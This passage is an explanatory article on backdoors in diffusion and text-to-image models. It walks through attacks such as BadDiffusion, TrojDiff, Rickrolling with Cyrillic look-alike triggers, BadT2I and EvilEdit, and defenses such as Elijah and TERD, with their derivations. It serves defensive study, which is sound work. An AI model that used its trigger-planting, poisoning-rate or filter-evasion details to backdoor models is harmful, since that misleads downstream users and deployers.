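# Finding and removing backdoors in diffusion and text-to-image models

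## How image generators work and how a backdoor gets into one

A diffusion model is a neural network that produces images by starting from random noise and removing that noise a little at a time. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download, use a written prompt to guide this process. A backdoor (some papers write "trojan") is behavior an attacker hides in a model. The backdoored model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a pattern in the starting noise or an odd character in the prompt. It then produces an output the attacker chose in advance, called the backdoor target.

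Researchers had studied backdoors in image classifiers for years before anyone tried them on diffusion models. A small colored patch on a photograph, for example, might force a classifier to output the label "dog". Late in 2022, two groups showed that image generators can be tampered with in the same way. Researchers then worked on defenses that recover the unknown trigger from a suspect model, catch triggered prompts as they arrive, or repair the model without ruining its pictures. Nearly all of these defenses depend on the details of how the generators turn noise into an image.

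### From noise to picture

Training begins by spoiling good pictures. Over a fixed number of steps $T$, a schedule mixes more and more noise into a training image until nothing recognizable remains. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, a survey of the field, give the standard formula for the noisy image at step $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

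Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\varepsilon$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product $\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_t$ of numbers below one, so it shrinks as $t$ grows. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, the image has a weight of 0.5 and the noise about 0.87. By the last step, the image's weight is close to zero. The formula gives the noisy image at any step directly, so training doesn't have to compute the earlier steps.

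The network, usually a U-Net (a design that shrinks an image and then expands it again), receives $x_t$ and the step number and outputs a guess $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ at the noise. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the squared error small:

$$\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) \rVert^2$$

No term in this loss describes a good picture. The network learns that indirectly, because separating noise from an image requires a fairly exact model of what images look like. The loss also includes no check on where the noisy examples come from, and several of the attacks below exploit this.

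To generate an image, a program draws pure noise $x_T$ and runs the network again and again, counting down from $T$ to 1. Each time it subtracts a scaled share of the predicted noise and adds back a small fresh dose:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - w_t\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad w_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The factor $w_t$ sets how much of the predicted noise to remove, $z$ is the fresh noise, and $\sigma_t$ is its size. The classic version, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), used 1,000 such steps. A later variant, DDIM, skips steps, which makes it faster but loses some quality. These procedures are called samplers, and users can swap one for another without retraining the network. Some samplers add no fresh noise, so the starting noise and the prompt, if there is one, determine the picture.

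### How a prompt steers the picture

Stable Diffusion has three main parts, which Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* before attacking one of them. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors $c$, one per token (a word or a piece of a word). It comes ready-made from CLIP, a separate model that learned to match images with captions. An image autoencoder compresses pictures into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent space, and expands them at the end. The denoiser works entirely inside the latent space, where each step takes less computation. It takes the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number and $c$, and predicts the noise.

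The prompt reaches the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, write the operation as

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V, \qquad K = W_k c, \quad V = W_v c$$

The queries $Q$ come from the noisy image, one for each location. The matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ turn each token's vector into a key and a value. Comparing a location's query with all the keys gives a set of weights that sum to one, and the location receives the average of the values under those weights. The constant $d_k$, the length of a key, keeps the numbers in a workable range. For the prompt "a dog on a beach", the locations that will become the dog tend to put much of their weight on "dog". The weights for one token, arranged as a picture, form its cross-attention map.

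Most systems then exaggerate the prompt's influence. The denoiser makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler combines them:

$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

At a guidance scale of $s=1$ this is just the prediction with the prompt. Larger values push the image further toward the text.

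A text-to-image model therefore has two inputs that can carry a trigger, the noise and the prompt, and several places where an attacker can put altered weights. The early attacks differ mainly in which of these they use.

### Triggers in the starting noise

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, put the trigger into the noise. They demonstrated their attack, BadDiffusion, on a model that generates faces. The backdoored model still produced faces from ordinary noise, but when the noise contained an image of a pair of eyeglasses, it produced one particular picture of a cat, whatever the rest of the noise looked like.

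BadDiffusion changes the training but not the sampler or the architecture. For part of the data, the noising process ends in noise centered on the trigger, and the network also learns to turn that noise into the attacker's target image, a cat. The trigger shifts the distribution of the noisy intermediate images. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) expresses this shift in one formula for BadDiffusion and its two main successors.

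On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel images, tampering with 5 percent of the training samples was enough for the attack to work with most combinations of trigger and target, in some cases after only ten passes over the data. The face model, at 256 by 256 pixels, needed 20 percent. Image quality on clean noise also held up. When tampered samples made up less than 30 percent of the data, the backdoored CIFAR-10 models scored better than the clean model they started from, so comparing quality scores before accepting one of these models would not reveal the backdoor.

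*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) widened the choice of triggers and targets. The trigger can be a whole picture, such as Hello Kitty, blended into the noise, or a patch, such as a white square in one corner. The target can be a class of images in the model's training data, a class outside it, or a single image, such as Mickey Mouse. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, attacks targeting a class in the training data succeeded on up to 96.9 percent of triggered samples, and attacks targeting an outside class always succeeded on more than 98 percent.

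TrojDiff achieves those figures only if the attacker runs the generation or controls the software that runs it. To generate from triggered noise, it uses the attacker's own sampling procedure, which accounts for the trigger at every step, while the unsuspecting user keeps the ordinary sampler. BadDiffusion requires only a change to the starting noise.

About six months after introducing BadDiffusion, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) showed in *VillanDiffusion* that it fails with deterministic samplers, which add no fresh noise. The network has to learn a correction proportional to the trigger, and by their derivation the correction is twice as large for a deterministic sampler as for one that adds noise at every step. BadDiffusion teaches the network the smaller correction, while VillanDiffusion fits the correction to the sampler. VillanDiffusion worked on CIFAR-10 with seven samplers at a poisoning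 rate of about 10 percent, and it also worked on latent diffusion models and on score-based models, a related family. A backdoor fitted to one kind of sampler may hardly show under another, so a test that uses only one kind could miss it.

### Triggers in the prompt

Activating a noise trigger requires control over the noise, but most users of text-to-image systems only enter a prompt. The prompt is therefore a more natural place for a trigger in those systems.

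Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, altered only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, and inserting a single backdoor took less than two minutes. Their best-known trigger is a Cyrillic "o" in place of the Latin one, which looks the same to a reader but is a different character to a computer. When a prompt about boats on a lake contained the Cyrillic letter, the model produced pictures of the singer Rick Astley. The altered encoder maps the triggered prompt to the vectors that a clean encoder would give to the attacker's hidden prompt, and the unchanged denoiser generates an image from them. In a milder version, the trigger changes one attribute of the scene and leaves the rest.

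Zhai and colleagues object that attacking the text encoder gives limited power over the image, because it leaves the diffusion process intact. This seems fair, since an altered text encoder can make the model draw Rick Astley but can hardly make it put a fixed block of pixels in one corner. Their own attack, BadT2I, fine-tunes the denoiser instead. During training, a frozen clean copy of the denoiser serves as a reference to preserve behavior on ordinary prompts, while the model learns a new meaning for prompts that contain the trigger. The attack needed as few as 2,000 training steps, and swapping one object for another needed at most 500 image-text pairs.

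VillanDiffusion can also hide a trigger in the caption while the text encoder stays frozen, but Chou and colleagues found that the choice of word matters. The odd string "mignneko" worked well on both of their datasets, while "anonymous" worked on captioned faces but did badly on captioned Pokémon pictures. They suggest that if a trigger barely changes the caption's vectors, the denoiser can't distinguish triggered captions from clean ones, so the target starts to appear for clean prompts too. A working trigger in this type of attack therefore has to change the text embedding noticeably, and a defender can look for that change.

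Personalization is a shorter way to insert a backdoor. This ordinary feature lets a user teach the model a new concept, such as the user's own dog, from a handful of photographs. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2024) used it to teach the model the wrong meaning for a word by pairing the word with mismatched photographs. The word can be a new token or one the model already knows. Backdoors that used new tokens were more effective and harder to notice.

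EvilEdit, an attack by Wang and colleagues, needs no training images. It edits the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ in the cross-attention layers so that the trigger phrase gives nearly the same keys and values as the target phrase. The edit changes 2.2 percent of the model's parameters and takes under a second on a consumer graphics card. In their example, the model draws a speed limit sign when the prompt contains "stop sign". The method can also preserve the usual meanings of the separate words in a trigger phrase, such as "beautiful" and "cat" when the trigger is "beautiful cat". The attack succeeded on up to 100 percent of triggered prompts, and on up to 90 percent after the whole model was fine-tuned for 1,500 steps, so users can't rely on ordinary customization to remove a backdoor.

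The heavier attacks may also come to need less compute. *STEDiff*, an ICLR 2026 paper, reports spatial and temporal redundancy in the fine-tuning that most of them rely on.

### What the attacker makes appear

The simplest backdoor target is a fixed image, such as BadDiffusion's cat. A patch target puts a preset block of pixels on an otherwise normal picture, as one version of BadT2I does. An added-object target inserts something the prompt never mentioned, such as a dog on a beach that should be empty. The attribute backdoors of Struppek and colleagues can do this. A replaced-object target swaps one object for another, so adding BadT2I's trigger to the prompt "a dog sits in an opened overturned umbrella" produces a cat in the umbrella. A style target keeps the content but changes the look, for example by making every triggered picture black and white.

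A backdoor that produces a fixed image is easier to catch than one that replaces an object, because its output is the same every time. When an object is replaced, the image still varies with the rest of the prompt, and any single output looks like an ordinary picture. Often nobody can tell that a cat is the wrong object without reading the prompt.

Most of the published examples are deliberately mild. Researchers worry about worse ones, such as pornographic or violent images that get past a content filter, or hidden bias against a group of people. Wang and colleagues also describe a less direct harm, in which someone trains a traffic-sign recognizer on the generated "stop signs" without looking at them first. An owner can also plant a harmless backdoor as a watermark to prove where a model came from, so a hidden trigger is not always evidence of an attack.

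### How the experiments keep score

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that yield the backdoor target. For a classifier, it can be calculated by counting labels. Struppek and colleagues point out that it fits generators poorly because success is partly a matter of judgment, such as whether a picture counts as Rick Astley. In practice, researchers use another model or a numerical cutoff to decide, so success rates from two papers may not measure the same thing.

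A firmer measure for fixed target images is the mean squared error (MSE), which averages the squared pixel differences between the output and the target. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images by local brightness, contrast and structure, and reaches 1 when they are identical. Neither is much use when the backdoor replaces an object, because no single correct image exists.

Two other scores measure how well the model still works on ordinary inputs. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, using features extracted by an image-recognition network. Lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text by the similarity between the vectors that CLIP assigns to each. A good attack or repair keeps both scores near the clean model's values on ordinary inputs. Because both scores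 aggregate over many images, a backdoor that fires on one prompt in a million would not noticeably change them.

A detector's detection rate is the share of backdoored cases it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean cases it flags. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes the trade-off between the two. It is the probability that the detector gives a random backdoored case a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. A detector with a high AUROC can still work poorly in practice if triggers are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 carries a trigger, a filter that catches every trigger with a false alarm rate of 1 percent will also block about a hundred clean prompts for each triggered one.

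### What attackers and defenders can reach

Most papers on backdoors in image generators use similar threat models, or assumptions about the attacker. Training a large model costs too much for most people, so they download one or pay someone else to train one. The attacker is whoever supplies the model. In the scenario of Chou and colleagues, the user runs a few quality checks, such as FID against the training data, and accepts the model if it does as well as advertised. The attacker fully controls training but doesn't know what the user will later ask for. Struppek and colleagues assume a less powerful attacker, who supplies only a text encoder that the victim plugs into an otherwise sound system. Adapters, which are small add-on files, can also carry a backdoor.

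Someone also has to activate the trigger. With a noise trigger, this is normally the attacker or software the attacker controls. With a look-alike character, it might be a malicious prompt-improvement tool that inserts the character into the user's text. Ordinary users will eventually type a phrase like "beautiful cat" on their own, and such a phrase is also the hardest of these triggers for a filter to flag as suspicious.

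A defender's options depend on their access to the model. Someone who has downloaded a model has white-box access, which means they can inspect its weights and every internal value during generation, and can retrain it. Chou and colleagues also assume that this user has a subset of the clean training data, which many defenses need but a real downloader may not have. A customer of an online service has black-box access and sees only the prompts and the resulting images.

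*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise between the two, which it calls gray-box. The auditor is an outside party, perhaps a government agency or a platform that passes requests on to many models. The company that runs the model keeps its weights secret but gives the auditor the noise predictions from each generation, along with 500 clean samples as a baseline. The auditor checks those records for signs of a backdoor, and the company, which holds the weights, carries out the repair. The arrangement depends on a contract and on the company keeping honest logs. It would suit a company that has unknowingly deployed a backdoored model, which is the case the paper describes, much better than one that wants to hide a backdoor.

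## Why defenses that look for a target label fail on image generators

When Chou and colleagues backdoored a diffusion model in 2022, people defending classifiers already had a standard tool. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) showed how to detect a backdoor in a classifier and roughly reconstruct its trigger. It uses a form of trigger inversion, which means recovering an unknown trigger from the model by optimization. The method depends on the classifier having a list of labels.

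### Neural Cleanse on a cat-and-dog classifier

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023), which presents a defense built for diffusion models, explains the method using a classifier with only two labels, "cat" and "dog". Suppose an attacker trained it to output "cat" whenever a small white square appears in the corner of a photograph. The defender has the model and some correctly labeled clean photographs, but doesn't know about the square.

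The defender begins with the label "cat" and the dog photographs. An optimizer searches for one pattern that turns all of these dogs into cats. Neural Cleanse describes the pattern by its colors $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel and sets how far the pattern covers the photograph $x$:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

The optimizer then minimizes

$$\ell\big(y, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

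Here $f(x')$ is the classifier's output, $y$ is the label under test, and $\ell$ is the classification error. The term $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels covered. The program adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern flips more than 99 percent of the photographs while covering as few pixels as possible. The defender then repeats the search for "dog", using the cat photographs.

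Making a clean classifier label every dog as a cat takes a large change to the images. In the backdoored classifier, the white square alone is enough, so the smallest pattern that produces "cat" can't be larger than the square. If that pattern is far smaller than the one for "dog", then "cat" is probably the backdoor target and the pattern approximates the trigger.

To decide whether a mask is far smaller than the rest, Wang and colleagues take the median of all the mask sizes and measure how far each mask is from it. Their unit is the median of those distances multiplied by 1.4826, and they flag a label if its mask is more than two units below the median size. This test could never flag either label in the cat-and-dog example, because two masks are always equally far from their median. Each is 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, units away, whatever the mask sizes. The test needs many labels, most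 of them clean, to establish what size is normal.

The classifiers in the experiments had between 10 and 2,622 labels. All six backdoored models scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. In one face recognizer with 1,283 labels, the test also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor. A full search of that model took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds per label. The recovered patterns activated the backdoors reliably but didn't match the triggers exactly. In another face recognizer, the original trigger covered 576 pixels, while the recovered mask added up to 171.

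### What is missing in a generator

A generator has no labels for the defender to try one by one. Even a small CIFAR-10 model outputs 3,072 numbers with 256 levels each, so the count of possible images has about 7,400 digits, and any of those images could be the backdoor target. The attacker might also swap an object or change the style, in which case there is no single target image. The defender therefore has no value to use for $y$ and can't compute the first term of the loss.

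Some classifier defenses add the recovered trigger to clean images of the victim class, the class the attacker wants the model to misread, and count how many change label. If more than, say, 90 percent do, the defense classifies the model as backdoored. An and colleagues point out that defenders can't make this count for a diffusion model. Any change to the starting noise alters the picture somewhat, so an altered picture is not evidence of a backdoor. Noise also has no victim class, which is partly convenient because a defender can draw unlimited clean noise and doesn't need labeled photographs.

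Comparing pattern sizes doesn't help, because a search that isn't tied to a label yields only one pattern per model. There is also little reason to expect that pattern to be small. Attackers keep triggers on photographs small so that people won't notice them, and those in the Neural Cleanse experiments covered about 1 to 7 percent of the image. Hardly anyone looks at starting noise, so triggers there don't need to be small. The standard BadDiffusion triggers on CIFAR-10 filled a square 14 pixels wide, about 19 percent of the image, and shrinking the gray box trigger made the output match the target less closely. TrojDiff can use an entire picture as the trigger by blending it into the noise.

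As a workaround, a defender could attach an image classifier to the generator and, for each of the classifier's labels, search for a noise pattern that makes every generated picture match that label, such as "cat". This might catch a TrojDiff backdoor whose target is one of the labels, but it would miss a Mickey Mouse target if the classifier had no such label. Each search would also have to run through the whole generation process, which can take 1,000 passes through the network. The search might also flag clean models, since the starting noise influences what a picture shows even without a backdoor.

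An and colleagues argue from how Neural Cleanse works that it can't easily be adapted to image generators. They did not compare their own defense with any classifier method. Their argument seems sound to me where it concerns labels, but the need for a target label is not the only weak point of Neural Cleanse here.

These inversion methods also assume that the trigger is a fixed pattern. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) found that such methods miss backdoored classifiers whose trigger is a change of style. Prompt triggers don't fit the assumption either, because the mask formula blends colors, and a Latin "o" can't be blended with a Cyrillic one.

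### Filtering suspicious inputs

Other classifier defenses inspect each input without changing the model. *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes filters that examine a network's activations or the frequencies in an image. These filters work on photographs because neighboring pixels mostly resemble each other, and a pasted square trigger disrupts that pattern. In Gaussian noise, neighboring pixels are unrelated, so a filter tuned to photographs would flag every input, with or without a trigger.

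A defender can still check the noise, because clean noise has an exactly known distribution. A simple statistical test could find a large solid patch, but an attacker might respond by scattering the trigger. For example, the trigger might shift 588 of a CIFAR-10 model's 3,072 input values up or down by 0.5, in no visible order. The sum of the squared values then rises by 147 on average, less than twice its normal standard deviation of 78, so a test based on that sum would miss many triggers or block many clean samples. A defender who knows the pattern can measure how strongly it is present in the noise, and on that measure, triggered samples lie about 12 standard deviations from clean ones. Mo and colleagues therefore recover the trigger first and then use it to screen the noise.

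They exclude prompt triggers, arguing that cleaning the text encoder or having a person inspect the input easily stops them. This is too optimistic. BadT2I and EvilEdit alter the denoiser, so cleaning the text encoder would not remove their backdoors, and a person reading the words "beautiful cat" would see nothing wrong.

### Earlier experiments on GANs

Some of these difficulties had already appeared in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. A GAN turns a short list of random numbers into an image in a single pass. It is trained in competition with a second network that learns to tell its images from real ones. Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) knew of no backdoor attack on GANs before the one in their paper, *BAAAN*. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) tested several attacks and possible defenses in *The Devil is in the GAN*.

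The paper's main experiments used one particular list of random numbers as the trigger and an icon of a devil's face as the target. They compared BAAAN with three attacks that the paper introduces. TrAIL trains a generator from scratch with an added penalty for missing the target. ReD retrains a finished generator to produce the devil as well as its normal images. ReX leaves the original weights unchanged and adds new units beside them.

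Rawat and colleagues first generated a million images from each model and looked for the one closest to the devil image. They then used an optimizer to search for an input that would produce the devil image. The table gives the squared distance from this target for models that generate handwritten digits, so a low number means the defender found the devil image.

| Model | Closest of a million images | Closest image found by optimization |
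|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,820 | 821 |
| BAAAN | 1,824 | 0.08 |
| TrAIL | 882 | 0.10 |
| ReD | 1,814 | 0.002 |
| ReX | 1,814 | 816 |

Random sampling revealed almost nothing. The network's output changes continuously with its input, so inputs very close to the trigger also give abnormal images. The chance of drawing one is therefore above zero, but it can be negligible. Even if every input containing only positive numbers gave an abnormal image, a model that takes 128 numbers would produce one about once in every $2^{128}$ samples.

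Optimization worked much better, but it needed the target image, a picture of the devil, in place of a target label. A defender can use this method to check for a suspected picture, but can't define the loss without one. Even with the target image, optimization didn't work against ReX on this model. Rawat and colleagues found a version that did, but it required knowing which weights the attacker had added.

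They also suggested looking for "sleeper" neurons, which stay inactive on ordinary inputs and might respond only to a trigger. In a preliminary test on the digit models, they switched off the less active half of the units in one layer. This spoiled the devil's face in their own three attacks and changed ordinary images little, but the face still appeared in the BAAAN attack. They didn't need to know the target to choose which units to switch off, but they did need it to measure the result. Another suggestion was to keep training the model on normal behavior until the trigger stopped working, but An and colleagues later found that doing this with plain fine-tuning did not work on a diffusion model.

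### Two defenses tried on BadDiffusion

Chou and colleagues tested two defenses against their own attack. One of them, adversarial neuron pruning, came from work on classifiers. Dongxian Wu and Yisen Wang introduced it in 2021, based on the idea that disturbing a backdoored classifier's weights in the right way makes it collapse to its target label. Disturbing a backdoored diffusion model's weights might similarly make it produce its target image without the trigger.

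The results were unstable. On a model with 5 percent poisoned data, the mean squared error between the recovered image and the true target fell from 0.062 to 0.030 over three rounds of optimization, then climbed to 0.106 by the fifth. The recovered image eventually turned black. With twice the learning rate, the error rose from the first round onward.

Chou and colleagues could identify the best round because they knew the target. A real defender would have a series of murky images and no way to tell which one to trust. This problem hardly arises with a classifier, because it is easy to recognize when the outputs collapse to a single label such as "cat".

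They discovered the other defense, inference-time clipping, by accident. At each step, the sampler uses the predicted noise to estimate the finished image. Clipping limits that estimate's pixel values to the normal range, from −1 to 1, before the next step. In one test, with a gray box as the trigger, a hat as the target and 20 percent poisoned data, clipping cut the structural similarity between the triggered output and the hat from 1.00 to 0.28. The FID of images generated from clean noise barely changed, from 8.89 to 8.90.

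Clipping is attractive because it requires no label, target or trigger, but it doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor. It also didn't remove this one completely, since a clean model with clipping scored only 0.03 on the same comparison. Chou and colleagues suspect that clipping weakens the trigger's influence and returns the process to normal, but they left the mechanism for later work. They also doubted that the defense would withstand more advanced attacks.

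### Signals that need no known target

Only the first term of the Neural Cleanse loss refers to a label. If a defender replaces that term with a quantity they can measure without knowing the target, the rest of the search can stay the same.

An and colleagues use the shift in the noise to search for the trigger without using the target image. BadDiffusion trains the network to make a correction proportional to the trigger, so a defender can look for a pattern that shifts the network's output in the pattern's own direction.

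Once the defender has a candidate trigger, they check whether the outputs are suspiciously alike by generating 16 images from noise that carries the candidate and averaging the distances between pairs. A backdoor with a fixed target image gives a very low average. The defender has to use other models known to be clean to decide what counts as low, because the same model has no other labels to compare with. Mo and colleagues object that a TrojDiff target can consist of many varied images, so the outputs need not look alike. The same objection applies to backdoors that swap an object or change a style.

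Abnormal internal values may also reveal a backdoor. In the traffic-sign classifier that Wang, Yao and colleagues tested, the trigger raised the average activation of the neurons most involved in the backdoor about sevenfold. They had decided not to search for such anomalies directly, because a rule that works on one network may not work on another. The cross-attention maps of text-to-image models are easier to interpret, and a defender can check them for a word with an unusual effect.

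## How a trigger can be recovered from the model: the derivations

Searches for a noise trigger start from the way an attacker builds poisoned training examples. BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion mix the trigger into the noising process on different schedules, but Mo and colleagues, who developed the defense TERD, write all three in one form:

$$x_t = a\,x_0 + b\,\varepsilon + c(t)\,r$$

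Here $x_0$ is the backdoor target, $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $r$ is the trigger. The weights $a$ and $b$ come from the ordinary noising process, so anyone with the model can calculate them. The attacker chooses the trigger's weight, $c(t)$, which grows from 0 for the finished image to about 1 at the last noising step, $T$. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, for example, $c(t)$ is 0.5 under BadDiffusion and about 0.87 under TrojDiff. TrojDiff also multiplies the noise by a blending factor $\gamma$, which TERD estimates along with the trigger.

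The attacker also has to teach the network what to output for these examples. For a clean example the right output is the noise $\varepsilon$. For a poisoned one it is

$$\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) \approx \varepsilon + d(t)\,r$$

where the output shift $d(t)$ differs from attack to attack. A defender can run the network on any input, but starts without knowing $r$, $d(t)$ or the target $x_0$.

### Looking for a shift at the first denoising step

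An and colleagues deal with the unknown shift by assuming that it is a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the trigger. The noise that a network predicts from clean input averages zero, so only the shift should remain in the average output. Elijah therefore searches for a candidate trigger $\tau$ that makes this loss small:

$$\big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[\varepsilon_\theta(\varepsilon+\tau,\,T)] - \lambda\tau \,\big\rVert, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

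The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon$ stands for an average over random noise. For CIFAR-10 models, Elijah approximates this average with 100 noise samples at a time. It starts with random numbers between 0 and 1 for $\tau$ and adjusts every value by gradient descent.

In principle the same relation should hold at every step, but at a middle step the defender doesn't know what the noisy images look like and would have to run the denoiser from the beginning to obtain some. At step $T$, where denoising begins, clean inputs are standard Gaussian noise and triggered inputs are the same noise with the trigger added. The defender can produce both without any images, and each evaluation takes one pass through the network.

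A single-pixel example shows how the search works and how it can fail. Suppose the true trigger is $r = 2$, and the network's average output is 1 when the mean of its input is within 0.5 of 2, and 0 otherwise.

| Candidate $\tau$ | Average output | $0.5\,\tau$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The loss is zero at the true trigger, but it is also zero when there is no trigger, so gradient descent can easily end at the wrong answer. Between 0 and 1.5 the loss is $0.5\,\tau$, so a search that starts at 1, or anywhere between 0 and 1, moves toward 0 and away from the trigger. The example exaggerates the danger, because real networks respond less abruptly and a pattern of thousands of values gives the optimizer more ways to find the trigger. But Elijah's loss doesn't rule out the zero solution, and a search that ends there makes a backdoored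 model look clean.

### When the size of the shift is unknown

Mo and colleagues object to fixing $\lambda$ in advance. They describe $\lambda = 0.5$ as a compromise between an output shift near 1 for BadDiffusion and a shift of 0 for TrojDiff, so it would be wrong for both.

Their figure for BadDiffusion appears to be a mistake. The training loss that Chou and colleagues give for the attack sets the output shift to

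$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

At the last step $\bar\alpha_T$ is almost 0, so the numerator is almost 1. The denominator contains $\alpha_T$, which describes that step alone and is 0.98 in the usual noise schedule, so the shift is about 1/1.99, or 0.50. It would be 1 only if $\bar\alpha_T$ replaced $\alpha_T$ in the denominator. An and colleagues reached the same number by trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on some of their models and keeping the one that gave the best detection.

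The objection does hold for TrojDiff. Chen and colleagues train the network to output plain noise even on poisoned examples, and their special sampler adds the terms that contain the trigger. In the one-pixel case, the average output would be 0 for every candidate, so Elijah's loss would be 0 only at $\tau = 0$. VillanDiffusion causes a milder problem, because its doubled correction for deterministic samplers would make the average output at the trigger 2 and the loss there 1. The two groups report different results for how badly Elijah does against TrojDiff, but the derivation gives no reason to expect it to succeed.

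TERD removes the unknown shift by subtraction. The defender adds the same candidate to two independent noise samples, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, and runs the network on each. Subtracting the known noise from each output leaves a remainder:

$$R_i = \varepsilon_\theta\big(x_t(\varepsilon_i,\tau),t\big) - \varepsilon_i$$

If $\tau$ is the true trigger, both remainders equal $d(t)\,r$, so their difference is zero for any $d(t)$. For example, if the two noise values for one pixel are 0.3 and −0.4 and the trigger shifts the output by 1, the network outputs 1.3 and 0.6, and both remainders are 1. Under TrojDiff, the outputs would be 0.3 and −0.4, and both remainders would be 0.

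A zero trigger passes this test too, since a good network predicts clean noise correctly and leaves no remainder. TERD therefore rewards larger candidates:

$$\lVert R_1 - R_2 \rVert - \eta\,\lVert\tau\rVert$$

The weight $\eta$ is 0.00005 for CIFAR-10 models and 0.0005 for models that generate larger images. It has to be small because the reward keeps growing with the candidate. The paper's text describes the penalty as an $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of absolute values, but its equation shows the Euclidean length, so anyone reproducing the method should check which norm the code uses.

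### What the triangle inequality guarantees

Mo and colleagues justify the subtraction with the triangle inequality. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the amounts by which the network's two outputs miss the values that the attacker trained it to give. Then

$$\tfrac12\lVert e_1\rVert + \tfrac12\lVert e_2\rVert \;\ge\; \tfrac12\lVert e_1 - e_2\rVert$$

The defender can't compute the left side, because it contains $d(t)$. On the right side $d(t)$ cancels, which leaves half of $\lVert R_1 - R_2\rVert$. If the attacker trained the network perfectly, the left side is zero at the true trigger. The right side must then be zero too, so the true trigger minimizes the first term of TERD's loss.

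The inequality does not work in the other direction. If both errors equal 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so a candidate can pass the test even when the network's outputs are far from those the attacker intended. In an extreme case, the network would copy its input at step $T$. Every candidate would then leave the remainder $\tau$ on both noise samples and score a perfect zero, and the reward for size would push the search toward ever larger patterns. Copying is close to the right behavior for a clean network at that step, because the input is almost entirely noise.

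Real networks don't copy so exactly when their input has an unfamiliar shift. Mo and colleagues say they observed that searches on clean models end near zero. Their detector relies on this, but it doesn't follow from the inequality. The reward for size also moves the minimum of the whole loss, so even in a perfectly backdoored model the search may settle slightly away from the true trigger.

### TERD's two stages

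TERD still needs a noisy image $x_t$, which depends on the unknown target under the unified formula. Its first stage uses only the noisiest 1 percent of the steps. With the usual schedule of 1,000 steps, the target's weight there is below 0.01 and the trigger's weight is close to 1, so the defender can replace the target with random noise. Mo and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the noisy versions of the target and of its replacement never increases as the step number rises. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

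After 3,000 rounds of this search, a second stage improves the estimate. A fast ten-step sampler generates an image from the current candidate, and this image replaces the random stand-in. TERD computes the loss both at the noisiest steps and at the nearly clean ones, where $x_t$ should almost equal the generated image. It averages the two losses and adjusts the trigger for another 1,000 rounds, sending gradients back through the sampler. The paper's formula for the nearly clean steps omits the noise. Without any noise, the two network outputs would be identical and cancel, so the software presumably keeps a little.

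The second stage only helps if the first has found a candidate close to the real trigger. Given a poor candidate, the model generates some ordinary image, and the search then uses that image as if it were the attacker's target.

### Following the shift through several steps

Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, return to An and colleagues' idea of an output proportional to the trigger, but calculate the proportion for each step. They start with a single noising step of BadDiffusion:

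$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{t-1} + \big(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\big)\,r + \text{noise}$$

Solving for $x_{t-1}$ shows how much of the trigger the denoiser must remove, namely $(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ times $r$. The ordinary sampler removes the network's output multiplied by $(1-\alpha_t)/(\sqrt{\alpha_t}\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t})$. Setting the two amounts equal gives an output of $\lambda_t r$, with

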